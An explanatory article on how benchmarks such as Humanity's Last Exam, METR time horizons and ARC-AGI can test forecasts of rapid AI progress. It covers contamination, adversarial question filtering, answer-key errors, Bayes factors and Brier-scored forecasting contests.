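# Independent benchmarks as tests of forecasts of rapid AI progress

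## What a benchmark can and cannot say about a forecast

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) give dates or probabilities for what AI systems will be able to do, and the dates vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task. Some leaders of AI companies expected general intelligence within one to four years.

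People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can compare forecasts with test results along the way, rather than wait to see who is right. A few forecasters, including the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote down the scores they expected. Many of the tests come from outside evaluators, meaning people or organizations that are not part of the company that made the model. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable at a given date. How much a result should change anyone's view of a forecast depends on how the testers built and ran the test and on what each side expected beforehand.

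### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a research community has adopted the set as its common way of comparing methods. MMLU, a typical benchmark released in 2020, has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

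Leading models now score above 90 percent on MMLU. Scores this close to the maximum no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, which researchers call saturation. Sarma's team found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are not evidence of a slowdown, because they have little room left to rise.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Wohnig's team cite an audit in which GPT-4 supplied masked MMLU answers in 57 percent of cases, well above chance. The usual defence is a held-out set, test items that the testers keep from developers so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions, has such a set. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers,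 released the benchmark in January 2025. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a private set back (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the public ones.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's instructions, memory, tools and number of attempts. In their own runs of HLE, the organisers give the model a short instruction to provide an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence, and a second model checks the answer against the key. Letting the model search the web changes the test, even though the questions stay the same. The original 2025 version of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses for up to half an hour, scored 26.6 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for the best model in the organisers'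 first table. But Deep Research also ran on a different model, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of browsing.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. If chemists with textbooks and an hour per question solve 60 percent of a set, then 60 percent is the baseline for chemists under those conditions, and first-year students would have a different one. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asks testers to state who the people were and to give them the same tools and time as the model. HLE has no human baseline for the test as a whole. An expert wrote each question and its answer, but that doesn't measure how a panel of experts would score on the exam.

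### "Adversarial" and "independent"

Both words turn up often in arguments about benchmarks, and people use them for different things.

Adversarial selection means choosing test items because current models fail them. HLE's organisers did this, with arithmetical consequences discussed below. Elsewhere "adversarial" describes the purpose of a tester who doubts a claim and builds a test to refute it. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy, partly reflects this purpose, as does the call by Sarma's team for "adversarial scrutiny" of influential forecasting models. In adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents agree on a test and write down what each of them expects before anyone runs it. A test can be adversarial in one of these ways and not in the others. Questions that every model fails may be irrelevant to the disputed claim, and a test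 that two opponents design together need not be hard.

An evaluator can be independent in its funding, its access to models or its control over publication. A group funded by charitable grants may still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and a company that pays for an evaluation may leave the tester free to publish any result. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They state that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for their own work and that donors had no influence on the findings. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, a form of reliance that would not show up in the usual funding disclosures.

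Keeping the questions secret helps against contamination but makes others depend on the test's owner. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the owner of a private test alone decides who may take it, when it changes and how the scoring works, and everyone else must trust the result.

### Why a low score does not refute a forecast by itself

A forecast is about what AI systems can do. What a tester sees is a score. Costa writes the relation between the two as an equation, here without its subscripts:

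$$Y = h(\theta;\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the score and θ is the model's ability. The protocol p covers the prompt and the harness, r is the compute budget for the model's answers, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is error. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa has not estimated any part of the equation and calls it an accounting identity. It is useful as a list of what can change a score while ability stays the same.

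Suppose a forecaster expects AI systems to do a junior researcher's work by the end of the year, and a sceptic replies with a set of research questions on which the best model scores 30 percent. The forecast implies a high score only if the harness gave the model suitable tools, the budget was large enough and the questions measure research work. A low score means that either the forecast or one of these assumptions is false, but it does not show which. Philosophers of science know this as the Duhem–Quine thesis. But the assumptions can be tested too. A forecaster who blames the harness can ask for a rerun with a better one, and if the score stays at 30 percent, the forecaster can no longer blame the harness.

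Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster gives each of the three assumptions a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Suppose also that a high score is certain if the forecast is right and all three hold, but has a 20 percent chance if any of them fails. Someone who is completely sure of the forecast should then put the chance of a high score at 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 78 percent, and expect a low score about one time in five.

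Using high scores to test a forecast also requires assumptions. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously. HLE is therefore indirect evidence for or against a forecast about research or paid work, whether scores are high or low.

### The Bayes factor

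A score that cannot refute a forecast outright can still favour one forecast over another. The Bayes factor measures how much more probable a result is under one forecast than under its rival. For example, forecasters who expect fast progress might give an 80 percent probability that the best score on some benchmark will exceed 70 by the end of the year. If those who expect slow progress say 70 percent, a score above 70 has a Bayes factor of 0.80/0.70, or 1.14, and provides almost no evidence for either forecast. If they say 10 percent, the factor is 8.

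A reader applies the factor by multiplying it by their prior odds. In the table, the reader starts by giving the fast view a 25 percent chance (odds of 1 to 3) and treats the two views as the only possibilities.

| Slow side's probability of a score above 70 | Bayes factor if the score is above 70 | Reader's new belief in the fast view | Bayes factor if it is not | Reader's new belief in the fast view |
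|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.14 | 28% | 0.67 | 18% |
| 10% | 8 | 73% | 0.22 | 7% |

A benchmark result favors one forecast over another only if the two sides gave it different probabilities, however hard the test is. If both sides expect models to fail a very hard test and the models do fail, the ratio of those probabilities is near 1. Both sides also have to write down their probabilities before the result is out, because afterwards people can easily misremember what they expected.

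In principle, several weak tests can together provide stronger evidence. Ten results with a factor of 1.14 each multiply to 3.8 if they are independent, but often they aren't. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one measurement programme, run by the evaluation group METR. A flaw in a programme's tasks could bias all of its results in the same direction.

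### The arithmetic of adversarial selection

When a benchmark's questions are chosen because a model fails them, both those who forecast rapid progress and those who doubt it should expect a low score. Choosing questions this way also produces a later rise in scores that looks like progress.

If a benchmark keeps only the questions a model failed, the same model can score higher on a second run without having improved, because language models usually have some randomness in their output. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of correctly answering each of 500 hard questions and a 70 percent chance on each of 500 easier ones. Its expected score on all 1,000 is 40 percent. In one run, it should fail about 450 of the hard questions and 150 of the easier ones. If only those 600 are kept, its score on them for that run is 0 percent by construction. In a second run, it should solve about 45 of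 the remaining hard questions and 105 of the easier ones, which is 150 out of 600, or 25 percent.

In general, if pᵢ is the model's chance on question i, the expected score on the second run is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

This is zero only if every pᵢ is 0 or 1, meaning that the model gets the same result on a given question every time. A stricter filter reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If we keep only the questions that the model fails twice in a row, about 450 remain, and a third run on them should give 16 percent.

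The filter, which keeps the questions a model fails, also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and a model solves 80 percent of the rest, it fails 190 of the 950 sound questions. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because the key counts a correct answer as an error. Bad questions therefore rise from 5 percent of the submissions to about 21 percent of what the filter keeps, and they stay in the benchmark unless human reviewers catch them afterwards.

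### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE was meant as the last broad academic exam of its kind, and its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. Before submission, each question was tested on four frontier models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this test and went on to human reviewers, and the public set contains 2,500.

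The first scores, from early 2025, were 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0 for o1, all of which had helped to filter the questions. The best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4 percent on the text questions. The organisers called the low scores "partially by design" and warned that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. As tests of a forecast, these scores have a Bayes factor close to 1, since anyone who knew about the filter would have predicted them. They do carry some information about the questions. The filter models' scores rebounded by 3 to 8 points, far less than the 25 in the worked example, so most of their failures were probably stable. Part of the rebound may come from the change of judge, from GPT-4o during filtering to o3-mini in the final runs.

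Wohnig and colleagues object that such a filter penalises the models used in it and makes every other model look better than it is. They count five filter models, while the organisers list four or six depending on the type of question. The objection holds to the extent that a model's failures are unique to it. If a model outside the filter tends to fail the same questions, the filter lowers its score too. The first table only partly supports the objection. The two best models were not used in the filter, but neither was Grok 2, which scored 3.0, below three of the four models that had faced every question.

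Wrong answers in the key were the larger problem. The organisers had not expected reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, so reviewers could miss the errors that the filter concentrates. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 30 percent of the answers to text questions in chemistry and biology were likely wrong. Phan's team checked a similar subset, using several reviewers per question and letting the question's author reply, and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18 percent. Counting every question to which any reviewer objected would have given 25 percent, so more than half of the difference between the two estimates comes from how an error is defined. For the whole public set, the organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent. If all of those disagreements were errors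 in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85 percent.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions change only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. One revision that does affect scores concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because different hardware routines round numbers differently, and the revision changed it to exactly 1, as the theory requires. An engineer might defend the original answer, and some of the other corrections are presumably judgement calls too.

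Models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points on the questions whose statement or answer had changed, and about 8 to 12 over the full text-only set. Dividing the second gain by the first gives the changed questions' share of the set, roughly a quarter for most of the models.

There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. The checkers could see frontier models' answers, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models disagreed with it than when models agreed. Corrections found this way raise scores. Zhai and most of the co-authors also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. However, Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, near the low end, so there is no sign of favouritism in the results.

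The corrections did not change the order of the seven models in the results table. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first before and after, with 40.4 percent on the original text questions and 48.2 percent on the corrected ones, and Grok 4.1 ranked last both times. The faulty key was therefore good enough to rank these models, but it could give the wrong result for a forecast with a threshold. For the same models, the forecast "Some model will score above 45 percent" is false on the original key and true on the corrected one.

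One forecast about HLE cannot be settled without adding terms that it left out. In the paper that introduced the exam, Phan and colleagues called it plausible that models would exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025, but they did not specify the tools, the budget, or how to judge the forecast if the answer key changed. When Zhai and colleagues ran the exam with the organisers' standard prompt, the best model from 2025 fell almost 10 points short on the original key and 2 points short on the corrected one. A system with web search might have exceeded 50 percent.

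The newest scores come from another version, HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the organisers launched on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score listed that autumn, at 80.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 71.3 percent and the weakest listed model 8.8 percent, so the subset still separates models well.

| Questions | When | Model | Score |
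|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, all public questions | early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| HLE, text only | early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% |
| HLE, text only | early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% |
| HLE-Verified, text only | early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% |
| HLE-Diamond | autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% |

The rise from 8 to 80 can't be read directly as a rate of progress, because the answer key and the set of questions changed along the way. Models have certainly improved a great deal on questions of this kind, since no correction of the key comes close to explaining the rise from 13.4 to 40.4 on the original text questions. The later gains are harder to interpret. Eight of the points between the third row and the last came from a change to the key, with the model unchanged. It is unclear how many more came from the choice of the 1,000 Diamond questions, and it will remain so until the same models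 have been tested on both sets. Costa calls for such overlaps whenever a benchmark changes version, and estimates from two older pairs of tests that detecting a 10 percent stretch in the scale would take some 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

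## Forecasts scored against benchmarks named in advance

Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting, because without them nobody can tell which forecasters are reliable. A few forecasts have now come due. Each needed a question with a measurable answer, a date, a scoring rule, and a resolution rule that the organisers wrote before anyone knew the outcome, so that they could settle the question. For example, if they ask for the best score on some benchmark on 30 June, they also have to decide whose reports count and whether the model may use a calculator.

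The Brier score, a common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. In a survey for 2025, the publication AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the median forecaster said 60 percent. OpenAI did raise the rating, so the forecast's score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The median was 30 percent for a higher rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 65 percent for one on model autonomy. OpenAI raised both, so those forecasts score 0.49 and 0.12. The average of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question,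 on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If someone believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. When the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and a range. If their 80 percent ranges are well calibrated, about four in five contain the outcome.

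### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool per question. The benchmarks were MMLU, the MATH set of competition problems, a video-recognition test and a test of whether image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them.

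When the forecasts were made, the best model solved 6.9 percent of MATH. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on video and somewhat slower on altered pictures.

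Google published the 50.3 percent result on the day the question resolved, apparently by coincidence. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. Checking a forecast on a single date is therefore an unreliable test when scores move in jumps.

Hypermind's interface may explain part of the forecasters' error, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it 90 percent likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026, with no such limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecast for 2025,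 just over 50 percent, surprisingly high, and he suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. One reader pointed out a precedent for such a jump: scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after the jump in scores. The June 2023 results, 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, both fell near the middle of his distributions.

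### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

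Survey respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on each of five benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some respondents had newer information than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
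| SWE-bench Verified | small software fixes in Python | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional hacking contests | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly good, except for Cybench. That judgement is now a little generous, because the OSWorld result was 66.3 percent when Epoch wrote it and was later corrected to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecast's error to almost 13 points.

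The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors partly cancelled. The starting figure and the outcome also came from different organizations. OpenAI supplied the starting figure of 24 percent, while the outcome came from Epoch, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7 percent.

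The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. A few forecasts on this benchmark were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on the seven tasks.

A forecast can be close to the final score and still be far off on the amount of progress. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but it implied a rise of 16.3 points from o3's 71.7 percent, and the actual rise was 9.2. Forecasters had argued that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly towards saturation. Epoch found both arguments sensible and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90 percent. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

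The forecasters' worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected it to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting value explains at most part of the error. Only 58 percent of the forecasters' 80 percent ranges contained the outcome for revenue, compared with between 70 and 87 percent on the benchmarks.

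Forecasters overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

### Why the results favoured neither side

Epoch also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the late group +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). People with short timelines tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, on FrontierMath for example, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall.

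One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they imply. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree partly over how well benchmark gains track progress towards machines that can do people's jobs, a question that scores on these five benchmarks could not settle. The survey also included few sceptics, since nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040.

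In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland wrote that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median forecast. But respondents who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, which undercuts even the naive reading. Lifland left himself off the leaderboard because he had decided how the 2025 questions resolved and chosen the scoring method. His *AI 2027* colleagues Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo placed 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked forecasters.

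AI Digest ran the survey again in January 2026, adding a question on uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI help. The 2026 questions run to the end of December, so nobody can score them yet. One asks about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to a matching market on Manifold, the resolution rule allows for METR replacing its tasks with a set of comparable difficulty. Phan's team included no such provision in their forecast about Humanity's Last Exam.

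Some 2026 forecasts looked out of date within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later she wrote that her forecast already looked too low, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

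### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and advance to superintelligence within the year. In February 2026 its authors graded their numerical predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted, and put the overall pace at about 0.65.

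In the scenario, the takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in the middle of 2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from here on, and adjusting for that moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

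The single figure combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The authors had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but they credited the best model with 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The uplift prediction also scored badly, but mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting level, as one of them explained to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts.

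The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions gives a pace of 75 percent, and the median gives 84 percent. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives 58 to 66 percent, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than capabilities. This choice made their own scenario look worse, so they probably didn't choose it to flatter their forecast.

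METR's 80 percent time horizon is harder to score because the forecast graph published in April 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the forecast pace when measured against the line on that graph, and at 1.04 times when measured against a corrected run of the same model. The corrected line makes sense for judging the model, but a forecaster's record should rest on what the forecaster published, because that is what readers saw.

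An outside reader had already tried the same exercise in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an October essay that put the scenario's August predictions "weeks, not months" behind. Commenters disputed this using much the same data. A one-month delay on a prediction made four or five months ahead is already a 20 to 25 percent slowdown, and one commenter calculated 33 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The essay also credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80 percent on that benchmark in August, while the AI 2027 team later counted 74.5. The gap probably comes from whether a model may make several attempts in parallel and submit the best, which the commenters also disputed. For OSWorld, the essay used scores from a revised version of the benchmark. There is no simple conversion between the two versions, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the revised one (36 percent, up from 28) and OpenAI's Operator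 scored lower (31 percent, down from 38).

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may be real, since AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that agentic coding, in which AI systems write and change software with little supervision, had moved faster than expected. But the August update also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the clearest misses. Removing expired predictions is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but it means the two totals can't be compared directly. The authors named public attention to AI as their biggest error and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. Kokotajlo used 75 percent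 as his own reading of the pace and moved his forecast for automated coding one month earlier because of it.

All these grades apply to the scenario, which was faster than its authors' median forecasts by the time they published it. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace could therefore still mean that some of the authors' own forecasts were about right.

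No one published a slow scenario with numbers for the same benchmarks. One commenter on the October essay doubted that even a committed sceptic's forecasts of the 2025 scores would have been much further off than those in the published scenario, and another expected to disagree with that scenario only from 2027. If they are right, the 2025 grades are weak evidence about the takeoff, which is the disputed part of the forecast.

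### A panel with slower expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The panel expects much slower progress than *AI 2027* does, so their forecasts can be compared. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

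The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. Over the three or four years after 2026, that is one doubling every two and a half to three years, whereas METR's 50 percent horizon had doubled almost twice a year since 2019. The medians of two questions need not reflect any one person's view, but together they imply a sharp slowdown that had not shown up in the data.

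*AI 2027* implies a much longer horizon than the experts forecast. According to AI Futures Project, a central version of its timelines model reaches an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or roughly 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is about 35 times the experts' figure, and to reach it from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. A result near either number would strongly favour one forecast over the other, which no result on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey could do. However, long horizons are hard to measure, and METR's tasks may give no reliable reading anywhere near 120 hours.

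The panel's median forecasts were also low for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, but the panellists disagreed substantially. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a best score of at least 60 percent by 2030.

The panel's question on artificial general intelligence resolves differently, by the panellists' own opinion. It asks when more than half of them will agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. These are forecasts of what most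 of the panel will believe, which is not quite the same as what AI can do. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised an earlier report over this distinction, after critics objected to how it had presented a similar question.

### The Marcus–Brundage wager

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The two also chose a panel of judges.

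Those stakes would make sense for an ordinary bettor only above a 91 percent chance of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). Here each man has pledged to donate his sum whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake, and the odds are weaker evidence of what they believe. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. The judges may take months after the deadline to decide, so all ten tasks are formally open.

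| Task | Main condition | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | explain plot and motives, know when to laugh | open |
| Understand a new novel | go beyond the literal text | open; Metaculus gave 99% by 2030 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* quality, no inventions | open |
| Learn almost any new video game | within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles | open |
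| Write legal briefs | persuasive, no invented cases | open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code | free of bugs, from a plain description | open; SWE-bench Verified covers only small fixes |
| Write books | Pulitzer level, little or no human help | open |
| Write screenplays | Oscar level, little or no human help | open |
| Make scientific discoveries | Nobel level, little or no human help | open |
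| Turn written proofs into checkable form | 20 out of 20 papers | open; Metaculus gave 90% by 2030 |

Only the proof task has a numerical pass mark, which the two men added after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording. The mark is strict, because a system that handles 95 percent of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time.

*2025 in AI predictions* lists another forecast by Marcus, that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. The wager is hard for Brundage because he needs AI systems to pass eight. Even if they pass the first six tasks and the proof task, he still needs one of the remaining three, which are a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery. The outcome could therefore depend on judges' opinion of a novel, even if his side is right about nearly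 everything that a benchmark can measure.

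## ARC-AGI: puzzles easy for people and hard for models

Most of the benchmarks in those contests consist of work that AI companies train their models to do, such as fixing software. But in 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the puzzles of his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, to be unlike anything in a model's training data. Ordinary people could solve the puzzles in all three versions of the test, while the frontier models available when each version came out failed nearly all of them. Models now solve more than 90 percent of the first two versions, and one model has scored 99.9 percent on the third under one of two test conditions.

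### Skill that training data can buy

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as only the product. Efficiency depends on the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much relevant practice it has had) and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two programs are equally skilled at a board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

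Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded a non-profit, ARC Prize, to run the benchmark. Its introduction to the series, *ARC-AGI Series*, warns that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. A model may do well on an exam because its developer had enough relevant data, and its score is then little evidence of how it would handle something new. ARC-AGI tests the prediction that such a model will do badly on easy problems unlike any it has seen.

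ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as people do, and rejects definitions based on economically valuable work. An AI system could therefore take over most office jobs and still not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition.

Critics have questioned both ARC-AGI's definition of intelligence as efficient learning and its puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that, unlike many real problems, each of the original tasks has a single correct answer, which the solver reaches by finding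 the simplest rule that fits the examples.

### One puzzle from each version

A version 1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells wide and 30 high. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one kind of task, the first grid contains several scattered shapes and the second contains only the largest. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. People take about 30 seconds on average. Each task has a different rule, so memorising one doesn't help with the next.

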